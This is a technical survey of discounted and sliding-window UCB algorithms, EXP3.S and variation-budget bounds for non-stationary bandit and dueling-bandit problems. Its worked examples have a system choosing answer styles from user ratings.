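# Discounted and sliding-window algorithms for non-stationary bandits and dueling bandits

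## The problem of learning while the best option changes

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of K options in each of T rounds, sees only the reward from that option, and tries to collect as much total reward as it can. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the model back to the design of medical trials and lists web search, advertising and pricing among its later uses. Each machine's odds are fixed in the basic version but change over time in the non-stationary version, so the machine that looks best in old data may no longer be the best. Discounted and sliding-window algorithms deal with this by giving old observations less weight or dropping them. It remains unclear how fast they should forget when the rate of change is unknown.

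Suppose a system chooses a brief, stepwise or chatty style for its answer to each question, and the user marks the answer helpful (a reward of 1) or unhelpful (0). Each style is an arm, each question is a round, and the total number of questions is the horizon T. The mean reward of a style is the probability that a user will mark it helpful. Users' tastes change over time. For example, students who want full explanations in October may want one-line answers the night before an exam.

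### Exploration, exploitation and UCB1

Choosing the style with the best record so far is exploitation. Trying another style to learn more about it is exploration, which usually sacrifices some reward because the other style may well be worse. A learner that only exploits can get stuck. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two arms. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each arm once, then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its single trial. Its average then stays at 0, so the learner never plays it again and loses 1/4 in expected reward in every remaining round.

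The standard remedy is the upper confidence bound, or UCB: choose the arm with the highest estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty. The best-known version, UCB1, comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. After playing each arm once, the algorithm computes for every arm i

index of arm i = (average reward of arm i) + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

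where t is the number of rounds so far and nᵢ the number of times it has played arm i. It then plays the arm with the highest index. Suppose the answering system has handled 100 questions:

| Style | Times played | Average reward | Allowance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Stepwise | 30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Chatty | 10 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

UCB1 plays chatty, the style with the lowest average, because ten ratings are too few to estimate its mean precisely. The allowance shrinks with each play, so if chatty's average stays at 0.50, its index drops below that of stepwise after about 16 more plays. An arm can have a high index because its average is high or because it has been played few times, and Slivkins points out that either is a reason to play it. The size of the allowance comes from a standard probability bound. For an arm with a given number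 of plays, the chance that its true mean lies above its average plus the allowance is at most 1/t⁴, or one in a hundred million at t = 100.

### Regret against a fixed arm and against a moving one

Regret is the expected reward a learner loses compared with some benchmark. When means are fixed the natural benchmark is the best single arm, played in every round. This gives static regret: T times the highest mean, minus the sum of the means of the arms the learner actually chose. When means move, the benchmark can move with them. Write μₜ(i) for the mean reward of arm i in round t, and aₜ for the arm the learner picks. Dynamic regret is then the expected value of

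Σₜ [ maxᵢ μₜ(i) − μₜ(aₜ) ]

so the learner competes in each round with whichever arm is best in that round.

A system can have zero static regret and still do much worse than one that adapts. Suppose there are only two answer styles, brief and stepwise. Brief answers always help the first T/2 users and never help the last T/2, while stepwise answers do the reverse. A system that always uses the same style collects T/2 whichever style it picks, so its static regret is zero. Switching from brief to stepwise at the halfway point would have collected T, so each fixed policy loses T/2 against that benchmark. With 10,000 questions, that means 5,000 unhelpful answers despite zero static regret. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out more generally that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in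 proportion to T.

UCB1 is efficient when the arms' reward distributions are fixed because it rarely tries inferior arms, but this also makes it slow to notice changes. It tries a clearly inferior arm only about log T times over a horizon of T rounds, so the gaps between trials get long. If that arm becomes the best during such a gap while the favourite's rewards stay the same, UCB1's ratings do not reveal the change. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any policy, including UCB1, whose regret grows only logarithmically when the distributions are fixed must suffer regret of order at least T/log T on some problem with sudden changes. This is hardly better than losing a constant amount every round.

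### Two errors of memory

When rewards change over time, a learner can misjudge an arm by using too few observations or ones that are too old. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting, in addition to the usual one between exploring and exploiting.

Suppose 70 percent of users found brief answers helpful until 100 brief ratings ago, when the figure fell to 40 percent, while stepwise answers stayed at 50 percent throughout. A learner that averages the last 400 ratings of each style has a standard error of only about 0.025. But three quarters of its brief ratings date from before the change, so its estimate for brief centres on 0.625, and it will almost always rank brief first. That error is bias, and more data from the old period would not reduce it. A learner that averages only the last 25 ratings of each style has no bias, but each of its estimates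 has a standard error of about 0.1, and it will rank the two styles wrongly roughly a quarter of the time. The best memory in this case reaches back exactly to the change, giving 100 ratings of each style and an error about 8 percent of the time, but choosing that length requires knowing when the change happened.

Real learners are worse off than this because they do not get equal numbers of ratings for each style. A window keeps only the most recent τ rounds, so it holds τ ratings split among the three styles, and a style the learner has stopped choosing may have none. A learner that forgets old data must therefore explore more. Discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB handle this when changes are sudden. Both these methods and the window lengths that suit gradual drift require a measure of how much the world changes.

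### Counting changes and adding up drift

There are two common measures. The first, S, counts breakpoints, the rounds at which the reward distributions change abruptly. Between breakpoints nothing moves. The second, the variation budget V, is an upper limit on the total movement of the mean rewards:

Σₜ maxᵢ | μₜ₊₁(i) − μₜ(i) | ≤ V

where the sum runs from the first round to the second-to-last. In each round only the arm that moves most counts towards the sum, so three styles that all fall by 0.1 at once use up 0.1 of the budget.

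If the appeal of brief answers falls from 0.7 to 0.4 overnight, S rises by 1 and the fall uses 0.3 of V. If the same fall happens over 3,000 rounds in steps of 0.0001, it still uses 0.3 of V, but S rises by 3,000. S suits sudden change but is nearly useless for drift, where every round is a breakpoint. V handles both but does not show when the changes happen. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two patterns that use the same budget, one spread over the whole horizon and the other finished in the first third. The learner observes neither S nor V, because both depend on the true means and it sees only noisy ratings of the arms it chooses.

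Any guarantee of low dynamic regret must assume some limit on how the best option changes. If a fair coin flip decided in each round which of two styles helps, past rounds would carry no information about the next one. Any learner would then choose wrong half the time on average, and its dynamic regret would grow in proportion to T.

### When users compare instead of rating

People often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score one. Slivkins notes that in web search, a numerical reward is only a crude proxy for user satisfaction, while a direct comparison of two result lists is much more reliable. A dueling bandit learns from such comparisons. In each round, the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the methods and groups them mainly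 by their assumptions about how preferences are generated.

The unknown quantity is now a preference matrix, the table of probabilities P(i, j) that arm i beats arm j. The two entries for any pair add up to 1, and each arm beats itself with probability 1/2. The matrix below applies to the three answer styles an example from Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*:

| Chance that the row style beats the column style | Brief | Stepwise | Chatty |
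|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Stepwise | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chatty | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The best style depends on how we define best. Brief is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other styles with probability above one half. Stepwise is the Borda winner because it has the highest average probability of beating the others, 0.745, compared with 0.51 for brief and 0.245 for chatty.

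Jamieson and colleagues think stepwise should win in a case like this, because it beats one rival by a wide margin and loses to the other only narrowly. It is also the safer choice when data is limited. Brief is the Condorcet winner only because of two entries of 0.51, and a learner would need thousands of duels to tell either of them from 0.49. They add that a Borda winner always exists, whereas a Condorcet winner may not. For example, there is none if brief beats stepwise, stepwise beats chatty and chatty beats brief, and they found none in a web-search dataset they tested.

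The argument on the other side is that users who see brief and stepwise side by side do prefer brief, if only just. The Borda score also depends on what else is on the menu. Take chatty away, a style that loses to both of the others, and the Borda winner switches from stepwise to brief. Nor do the two notions disagree only in invented cases. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), the Borda winner coincided with the Copeland winner, the arm that beats the most others, in only about 51 percent of the preference matrices examined. (A Condorcet winner, where there is one, is always the Copeland winner.)

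The Bradley–Terry model removes the conflict by assumption. Each arm i has a score sᵢ, and the chance that one arm beats another depends only on the difference of their scores:

P(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A lead of 0.5 gives a win probability of about 0.62, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. The arm with the highest score beats every other arm, and it does better against each opponent than any rival does, so it is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner. Cycles cannot occur, but the model cannot represent the matrix above. If brief beats both other styles with probability 0.51, those two must have equal scores, so the model gives stepwise a 0.50 probability of beating chatty when the true probability is 1.

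Regret carries over to duels, but it counts both arms. Under the Condorcet criterion, the loss of an arm is the winner's probability of beating it, minus one half, and the regret of a round is the average loss of the two arms chosen. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) defines the Borda version in the same way, from the gaps in Borda scores. The only sure way to have zero regret in a round is to pit the winner against itself, but the learner gains no information from that duel. In *ANACONDA*, Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) restate the case of two arms that swap places halfway through. The largest possible loss per round is now 1/2, so a learner that sticks to one arm loses T/4 against the moving winner, compared with T/2 when the rewards were 1 and 0.

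S and V also carry over. S counts changes of the matrix, and V limits the sum over rounds of the largest change in any entry. Both can badly overstate the difficulty. In an example by Kleine Buening and Saha, the first of three arms always beats the other two with probability 0.55, while those two alternate every round in beating each other with certainty. S and the total variation are both about as large as T, though the winner never changes and a learner could stay with it.

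### Reading the rates

Theorems in this field state how fast regret grows with T, leaving out constant factors and often logarithms.

| Horizon T | ln T | √T | T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Regret that grows more slowly than T is sublinear, so the average loss per round goes to zero. The exponent of T determines how quickly. Cutting the average loss to a tenth requires a horizon 100 times as long if regret grows as √T, and 1,000 times as long if it grows as T^(2/3).

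Regret can grow as T^(2/3) because an algorithm explores inefficiently. Slivkins analyses a learner that tries each arm N times and then commits to the apparent best. The trials add about N to the regret. An average of N ratings is off by about 1/√N, so the remaining rounds add at most about T/√N. These two terms are equal at N = T^(2/3), so the total regret is also of order T^(2/3). UCB1 adapts its exploration to the ratings it receives and reduces regret to about √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. √(KT) is the minimax rate, the slowest growth of worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee on fixed problems.

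The same exponent can also come from the problem itself. Besbes and colleagues proved that, under a variation budget V, no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret below the order of (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), so even a small fixed amount of drift makes worst-case regret grow faster than √T. The exponent also depends on how the winner is defined. For preferences that vary arbitrarily from round to round, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives √(KT) as the achievable order if one arm remains the Condorcet winner throughout. For the Borda criterion, it gives a lower bound of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), because the learner has to find out how an arm performs against every opponent, including weak ones.

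All of these bounds are worst-case. An upper bound means that expected regret stays below some constant times the rate on every problem that meets the assumptions. A lower bound means only that, for each algorithm, there is some problem on which expected regret is at least a constant times the rate. For fixed means, the hard problems are those in which one arm is better than the rest by a margin of order √(K/T). With three styles and 10,000 questions, that is about a percentage point, which is too small to detect quickly but large enough to add substantially to regret. Most problems are easier, and Foster and Rakhlin warn that minimax guarantees "may be overly pessimistic". If the gaps between arms are fixed and wide, the regret of UCB1 grows only like log T.

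A bound can also be true but too loose to be useful. For a style that trails the best by 0.01, the main term in the guarantee of Auer and colleagues is about 7,400 at T = 10,000, although playing that style in every round would add only 100 to the regret. A bound on total regret also doesn't determine when the losses occur. A system with dynamic regret of 464 over 10,000 questions may have lost a little throughout, or it may have served one group of users badly for a thousand questions in a row after their tastes changed.

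## Discounted and sliding-window UCB for sudden changes, 2002 to 2011

UCB1 assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dropped that assumption. One example they give is routing data packets through a network, where each route's performance may follow no stable pattern. In their model, an adversary fixes the reward of every arm in every round before play begins, and the learner has to do well whatever those rewards are.

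UCB1 is unsafe in this setting because an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict which arm it will play in each round, then give that arm a reward of 0 and the others a reward of 1. The learner therefore has to choose partly at random.

### EXP3 and EXP3.S

EXP3, the simplest algorithm of Auer and colleagues, keeps a weight for each arm. All weights start at 1. In each round it draws an arm at random, mostly in proportion to the weights, but it spreads a small share ε of the probability evenly over all arms so that it never stops trying any of them:

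probability of arm i = (1 − ε) × (weight of i / total weight) + ε/K

If the learner plays arm i, which had probability pᵢ, and receives reward x, it multiplies that arm's weight by exp(εx / (K pᵢ)) and leaves the other weights unchanged. With three answer styles and ε = 0.1, a helpful rating raises the weight of a style with probability 1/3 by about 11 percent and nearly doubles the weight of a style with probability 0.05. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the few ratings an unlikely arm gets, so on average the logarithm of each arm's weight grows by ε/K times its reward in every round, however rarely the learner plays it.

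For static regret, this gives a bound of 2.63√(TK ln K), or about 480 for three styles and 10,000 questions. But EXP3's weights add up rewards from the first round onwards, so old rewards count as much as recent ones. If brief answers lead stepwise ones by 0.2 for 3,000 rounds and then trail them by 0.2, the two weights will take about another 3,000 rounds to become equal.

EXP3.S adds one step. After each update, every arm's weight receives an equal extra amount,

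(eα/K) × total weight

where e is about 2.718 and α is normally set to 1/T. For three styles and 10,000 rounds, the extra amount is about one part in 11,000 of the total. A style's share of the weight therefore cannot fall much below 1/11,000, and a style that becomes the best has at most that deficit to make up, even if it was the worst for thousands of rounds. EXP3.S never deletes an old rating. It limits how large a lead old ratings can build.

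Auer and colleagues compare the learner with any sequence of arms, and their bound grows with the number of switches in the sequence. If the best arm changes S times and the learner knows S, it can choose ε so that its expected regret is at most of order √((S+1) K T log(KT)). If it doesn't know S, the bound they prove is of order (S+1) √(K T log(KT)). With 99 changes, the factor that depends on S is 10 if the learner knows S and 100 if it doesn't. If the learner doesn't know T, it can restart with T set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

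These guarantees hold for any rewards, but they are no tighter for easy problems. Even if nothing changes, the bound for EXP3.S grows slightly faster than √T, whereas UCB1's regret grows as log T when the gaps are fixed. That was a reason to look for a version of UCB that discounts or discards old rewards.

### The 2006 PASCAL challenge and discounted UCB

The first well-documented test of such a version was a 2006 competition on choosing which news item to show website visitors. The research network PASCAL ran the competition, which the company Touch Clarity had proposed. *Change Point Detection and Meta-Bandits for Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Hartland, Baskiotis and colleagues, 2007) describes the setup. A simulator set the probability that a visitor would click on each of five items, and an algorithm earned a reward for each click. There were six types of visitor, each with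 its own pattern of change. A run lasted a million rounds, meant to represent a few months of traffic.

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB at a PASCAL workshop that April. The algorithm multiplies the weight of every old observation by a discount factor γ in each round. *Multi-armed Bandit, Dynamic Environments and Meta-Bandits* (Hartland, Gelly and colleagues, 2006) compared UCB-Tuned with and without discounting. UCB-Tuned is a variant of UCB1 that explores less when an arm's rewards vary little. The table gives each version's average regret, in thousands, over 100 runs.

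| Visitor type | No discounting | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Best item changes often | 32.6 | 19.1 |
| Best item changes after long intervals | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| Mainly daily cycle | 60.2 | 6.9 |
| Mainly weekly cycle | 62.2 | 10.2 |
| Weekly cycle with small disturbances | 21.6 | 9.0 |
| Nothing changes | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Total | 230 | 59.7 |

Discounting cut the total by about three quarters. It also raised regret for the constant visitor from 400 clicks to 7,300, because the learner kept discarding good evidence and had to test bad items again to replace it. Hartland and colleagues' own method discounted only when a statistical test signalled a change. It kept regret for the constant visitor at 400 and brought the total down to 40,900. All these figures use the best settings found for each method on the challenge itself, which a website could not know in advance. In their 2007 paper, Hartland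 and colleagues found that the discount factor was the most sensitive parameter in their algorithms, and noted that how to set it remained an open question.

### Two formulas for forgetting

Discounted UCB had good results but no theoretical analysis until Garivier and Moulines provided one in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, which they circulated as a preprint in 2008 and published in 2011. They also introduced a new algorithm, sliding-window UCB. Like UCB1, both algorithms play each arm once and then choose the arm with the highest index, but they differ from UCB1 in which ratings they count.

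In discounted UCB, a rating that is n rounds old has weight γⁿ. Write Nᵢ for the total weight of arm i's ratings and n for the total weight of all ratings, which levels off at 1/(1−γ). With rewards between 0 and 1,

index of arm i = (weighted average reward of arm i) + 2√(ξ ln n / Nᵢ)

where ξ is a constant that controls how much the learner explores. The theory requires it to be above 1/2. If γ = 1 and ξ = 1/2, the formula is exactly that of UCB1.

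In sliding-window UCB, each of the last τ rounds has weight 1 and every earlier round has weight 0. Now Nᵢ is the number of times the learner played arm i within the window, and

index of arm i = (average reward of arm i in the window) + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / Nᵢ)

An arm with no plays in the window has no average, and the natural convention is to play it at once.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose an answering system has only two styles and both algorithms have a memory length of 4, so τ = 4 and γ = 0.75. Give each of them the same six ratings, where 1 means helpful:

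| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Brief | Stepwise | Brief | Brief | Brief | Brief |
| Rating | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight with the window | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight with discounting | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |

The window holds four ratings of brief, which average 0.50, and none of stepwise, so sliding-window UCB plays stepwise in round 7. Discounted UCB still counts the unhelpful rating from round 2, so its average for stepwise is 0. But the total weight for stepwise is only 0.32, so with ξ = 0.6 the allowance is 3.00. The index for stepwise is therefore 3.00, compared with 0.41 + 0.98 = 1.39 for brief, and discounted UCB also plays stepwise.

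Suppose the user marks that answer helpful. Both algorithms then have a higher index for stepwise again in round 8, and suppose that answer helps too. The estimates develop as follows, with the number or total weight of ratings in brackets:

| Estimate | After round 6 | After round 7 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, all ratings | 0.60 (5) | 0.60 (5) | 0.60 (5) |
| Brief, window | 0.50 (4) | 0.33 (3) | 0.00 (2) |
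| Brief, discounted | 0.41 (2.97) | 0.41 (2.23) | 0.41 (1.67) |
| Stepwise, all ratings | 0.00 (1) | 0.50 (2) | 0.67 (3) |
| Stepwise, window | none | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (2) |
| Stepwise, discounted | 0.00 (0.32) | 0.81 (1.24) | 0.91 (1.93) |

The system did not use the brief style in rounds 7 and 8, yet the window's estimate for it fell from 0.50 to 0 because two helpful ratings dropped out. The discounted estimate stayed at 0.41. Discounting reduces the weight of all the style's ratings at the same rate, so their average doesn't change until a new rating arrives. Their total weight falls, which raises the allowance until the learner tries the style again. Discounting also needs less memory, since it stores only an average and a total weight for each arm, while a window has to store the last τ choices and rewards so that old ones can be removed.

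### What a window costs

Garivier and Moulines bound the regret of sliding-window UCB by counting bad plays, rounds in which the learner plays arm i although another arm is better. Each bad play adds at most 1 to the regret, so limiting their number also limits the regret. Δ is the smallest gap between arm i and the best arm over the rounds in which arm i is not the best.

Some bad plays happen because the window holds too few ratings of arm i. The allowance is no larger than Δ/2 once the window contains 4ξ ln τ / Δ² plays of that arm. The horizon can be divided into about T/τ blocks of τ rounds. Each play stays in the window at least until its block ends, so the learner can play arm i only about 4ξ ln τ / Δ² times in a block before the window holds enough ratings. Over all blocks, the number of these bad plays is of order (T/τ) log τ. They recur because evidence that arm i is bad leaves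 the window after τ rounds, and the learner has to collect it again even if nothing has changed.

Other bad plays follow a breakpoint. For τ rounds, the window mixes ratings from before and after the change, so its averages can be badly wrong. The proof counts all τ of those rounds as lost, for a total of τS, without estimating how wrong the averages are.

In the remaining rounds, the window contains only current data and enough plays of arm i. Suppose every estimate is within its allowance of the true mean. Then arm i's index is at most its true mean plus two allowances, which is at most its true mean plus Δ. The best arm's index is at least its own true mean, which is at least arm i's true mean plus Δ. So, ties aside, a bad play happens only if an estimate is off by more than its allowance. The probability of this in any one round is of order (log τ)/τ, which adds another term of order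 (T/τ) log τ over T rounds.

That last probability was hard to bound. The standard bound on the error of an average, which UCB1's allowance is based on, applies only to a fixed number of ratings. Here the number is random and depends on the ratings themselves, because an arm that does badly gets fewer plays. Garivier and Moulines group the possible numbers, from 1 to τ, into bands, each wider than the last by a constant factor, and add up the failure probabilities over the bands. There are only about log τ bands, so this multiplies the result by about log τ. Applying the standard bound to each possible number separately would multiply it by τ.

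Together, the expected number of bad plays of arm i is at most

C (T/τ) ln τ + τS + (ln τ)²

where C is about 4ξ/Δ² plus a constant that depends only on ξ.

The proof for discounted UCB has the same structure, with 1/(1−γ) in place of τ, but old ratings never disappear completely. The rounds after a breakpoint are therefore counted as lost until the combined weight of the old ratings is negligible, which takes about log(1/(1−γ)) times the memory length. With a memory length of 283 and three arms, this is about 1,700 rounds after each change, by which time a rating from before the change has at most 0.2 percent of its original weight. Half of the allowance covers the remaining bias, which is why the formula for discounted UCB has a factor of 2 that the window formula lacks.

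### Setting the memory length

A short window makes the relearning term (T/τ) log τ large, and a long one makes the breakpoint term τS large. Garivier and Moulines balance the two with

τ = 2√(T ln T / S)

With this window, the breakpoint term is 2√(S T ln T). Since ln τ is no larger than ln T, the relearning term is at most C/2 times √(S T ln T). Regret is therefore of order √(S T log T). For discounted UCB they set

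γ = 1 − (1/4)√(S/T)

so the memory length is 4√(T/S). Both main terms are then of order √(ST) log T, which is worse than the window's rate by a factor of √(log T). The extra factor comes from the longer write-off after each breakpoint.

For 10,000 questions and two changes of taste, the formulas give these values, shown beside the ones that Garivier and Moulines used in a simulation of the same size:

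| | Formula | T = 10,000, S = 2 | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window τ | 2√(T ln T / S) | 429 | 4√(T ln T) ≈ 1,214 |
| Memory length 1/(1−γ) | 4√(T/S) | 283 | 4√T = 400 |

The two memory lengths in the third column are more similar than they look. If the learner plays an arm in every round, a discounted average with memory length 283 has about the same random error as a plain average of the last 566 ratings, because older ratings still contribute to the discounted average. The values in the simulation do not depend on S. The discount factor is the one the formula gives for a single change, and the window is twice the length the formula gives for that case.

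Both formulas require S and T in advance. The learner can again work around an unknown T by resetting γ or τ each time the number of rounds doubles, provided it knows how fast the number of changes grows. There is no similar workaround for an unknown S. If the system expects two changes and uses a window of 429, but 20 changes occur, the breakpoint term is 20 × 429 = 8,580 of the 10,000 rounds. With the right window, 136, it would be about 2,700.

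If changes keep coming at a constant rate, no memory length makes the average regret per round go to zero. With one change every 1,000 rounds, Garivier and Moulines's formula for this case gives a window of about 166 rounds, whatever the horizon T, and a regret bound proportional to T. If there are no changes, the best window is the whole horizon, which makes the algorithm ordinary UCB with logarithmic regret.

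The rates also assume that the gap Δ stays fixed as T grows. C contains 1/Δ², so reducing the smallest gap from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the main part of the relearning term 100 times as large. The EXP3.S bound has no such factor because it holds for every assignment of rewards. The two guarantees therefore differ, even though both bounds contain √(ST log T). *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no window achieves the best worst-case dependence on T, even with at most one breakpoint.

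### Why no policy beats √T

Regret of order √(T log T) for two or three changes is much larger than the log T that UCB1 achieves when the reward distributions stay fixed. Garivier and Moulines proved that most of this increase is unavoidable, using an argument about how often a learner tries an arm that it estimates to be bad.

In a stable problem where arm 1 is the best and arm K is clearly worse, a policy might play arm K 40 times in 10,000 rounds. If those rounds are divided into 40 epochs of 250, the policy plays arm K once per epoch on average. Suppose arm K becomes better than arm 1 during one randomly chosen epoch and then reverts, while nothing else changes. The only evidence of the improvement is in arm K's own rewards, and the policy can expect to see about one of them before the epoch ends. One reward is usually too little to detect the change, so the policy will keep playing arm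 1 for most of the epoch and lose the new difference in expected reward between the two arms in nearly every round.

In general, a policy that plays arm K about N times can miss an epoch of length about T/N. Since each of those N plays also costs something in the stable problem, the theorem takes the form

(regret with the change) ≥ C′ × T / (regret without it)

The constant C′ depends on the size of the gaps and on how easily arm K's rewards before and after the change can be told apart. The inequality holds for any policy that plays arm K neither extremely rarely nor for a large part of the horizon. If such a policy has regret of order log T in the stable problem, as UCB1 does, its regret in the problem with the change is at least of order T/log T. The two regrets cannot both be below √(C′T), because their product would then be less than C′T. Policies that play arm K extremely rarely or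 for a large part of the horizon are easy to handle separately, so every policy has regret of order at least √T on one of the two problems.

This argument needs only two breakpoints and, unlike the worst case for fixed means, does not need gaps that shrink as the horizon grows. To keep regret low on both problems, a learner has to play apparently inferior arms about √T times. Sliding-window UCB plays them roughly that often because it keeps relearning, so its rate matches the lower bound up to a factor of √(log T) when the number of changes is bounded. Because the theorem covers only two breakpoints, it does not show that regret must also grow with √S.

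### Two simulations

Garivier and Moulines tested the algorithms on two small problems with rewards of 0 or 1. The first has three arms and 10,000 rounds. The probability of a reward of 1 is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2 throughout. For arm 3 it is 0.4, except from round 3,000 to round 5,000, when it is 0.9. A learner that always played arm 1 would have a regret of 0.4 × 2,000 = 800.

They compared discounted and sliding-window UCB, both with ξ = 0.6, against UCB1 and EXP3.S. They used the true number of changes to set the parameters of EXP3.S, but not to set the memory lengths of discounted and sliding-window UCB. Even so, these two algorithms adapted to the changes much faster than EXP3.S and UCB1 and ended with less regret. Sliding-window UCB did slightly better than discounted UCB.

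UCB1 did best at first and reacted quickly when arm 3 improved. It had played arm 3 relatively seldom by then, so the allowance was wide and a few good results were enough to change the ranking. It reacted much more slowly when arm 3 fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. By then UCB1 had up to 2,000 ratings of arm 3, with an average near 0.9. If it had the full 2,000 and kept playing arm 3, it would need another 8,000 ratings to bring the average down to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds were left. Arm 1's allowance makes the switch happen sooner, but Garivier and Moulines report that it still took "a very long time". By the same calculation, the average would reach 0.5 after about 970 rounds with a window of 1,214 filled with ratings of arm 3, and after about 640 with a discounted average of memory length 400.

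EXP3.S is slow for another reason, its small ε, which is about 0.06 with the parameters in this test. When arm 3 moves 0.4 ahead of arm 1, the ratio of their weights takes about 120 rounds to change by a factor of e, and it may have to change by several factors of e before arm 3 dominates. The small ε protects the algorithm against an adversary but slows its response when the rewards are merely random. Garivier and Moulines still expect EXP3.S to be more robust when rewards do not behave like random draws.

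The regret bounds do little to explain these results. Arm 3 trails arm 1 by only 0.1 for most of the run. With the window of 1,214, the theorem's upper bound on the number of times the learner wrongly plays arm 3 is over 14,000, which is more than the 10,000 rounds in the run. The evidence for the algorithms at this scale comes from the simulation, which tests a single pattern of change with one memory length for each method.

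Discounting fared much worse in a later comparison. Chen (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, built a simulator from two real datasets, MovieLens-1M and Open Bandit, and tested both sudden and gradual changes. Sliding-window UCB performed well with a good configuration, but discounted UCB's regret grew in proportion to T. One possible reason is that discounted UCB's allowance is twice that of sliding-window UCB for the same ξ, memory length and share of plays. If the memory is short, this allowance can stay larger than the gaps between the arms, so that the learner never stops exploring.

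The second simulation of Garivier and Moulines has two arms and no sudden changes. Arm 2 pays with probability 0.5 throughout. Arm 1's probability follows a cosine wave,

0.5 + 0.4 cos(6πRt/T)

so it moves smoothly between 0.9 and 0.1, and R sets the number of cycles. The best arm changes twice in each cycle, and around each crossing the two arms are almost impossible to tell apart. Discounted and sliding-window UCB performed almost equally well here, and UCB1 and EXP3.S again had more regret. Longer runs and more frequent changes gave the same ranking. The theorems for sudden changes are no help with this problem, because S is close to T, and near the crossings Δ is close to zero, which makes the factor 1/Δ² enormous.

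## Variation budgets for gradual drift, 2014 to 2021

When means move a little in every round, as in the cosine test, nearly every round is a breakpoint. For T = 100,000 and S close to T, the window formula of Garivier and Moulines gives about 7 rounds, however small the movements are. Seven ratings are far too few to rank two answer styles, and if each style's appeal moves by only 0.00001 per question, the eighth most recent rating is almost as informative as the seventh. The regret bound is also useless here, because its breakpoint term τS is almost seven times the largest possible regret.

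The variation budget V, which Besbes and colleagues applied to bandits in 2014, avoids this by adding up the sizes of the changes in the means instead of counting them. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, prefer it to S for that reason. The means may jump, drift or oscillate in any way within the budget, provided their path does not depend on the learner's choices. The learner knows T and V but not the path. For V between 1/K and T/K, Besbes and colleagues found an algorithm whose regret matches their lower bound of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a factor of (log K)^(1/3).

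### The worst way to spend the budget

The lower bound comes from a problem that an adversary could build for any learner by dividing the horizon into blocks of L rounds. At the start of each block, the adversary draws one arm at random to be the good arm. For the whole block, that arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ, and every other arm does so with probability 1/2. The draws are independent, so what the learner finds out in one block doesn't help it find the good arm in the next.

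The learner loses Δ whenever it plays a wrong arm, so the adversary wants Δ to be as large as possible without letting the learner find the good arm quickly. In L rounds a learner can collect about L/K ratings of each arm, and an average of that many ratings has a random error of order √(K/L). If Δ is a modest fraction of this error, no learner can reliably identify the good arm before the block ends. (The 2019 journal version by Besbes and colleagues sets Δ to a quarter of √(K/L).) The learner therefore loses Δ in a constant share of the L rounds, so its regret per block is of order √(KL). Over T/L blocks, the total regret is of order T√(K/L).

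Shorter blocks thus mean more regret, and only the budget stops the adversary from making them very short. When the good arm changes, one arm falls by Δ and another rises by Δ. Only the largest movement in a round counts, so each change uses Δ of the budget, and all the changes together use at most ΔT/L. With Δ of order √(K/L), this is about √K × T / L^(3/2). Setting it equal to V gives the shortest blocks that the budget allows:

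L = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3)

Putting this L into T√(K/L) gives the rate (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For two answer styles, 100,000 questions and V = 1, each block is 2,715 questions long and the better style leads by 0.68 percentage points. Even a learner that knew where the blocks begin and had seen all 2,715 ratings in a block would pick the wrong style about 36 percent of the time. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.36 × 0.0068 per question, or about 250 helpful answers over the 100,000 questions.

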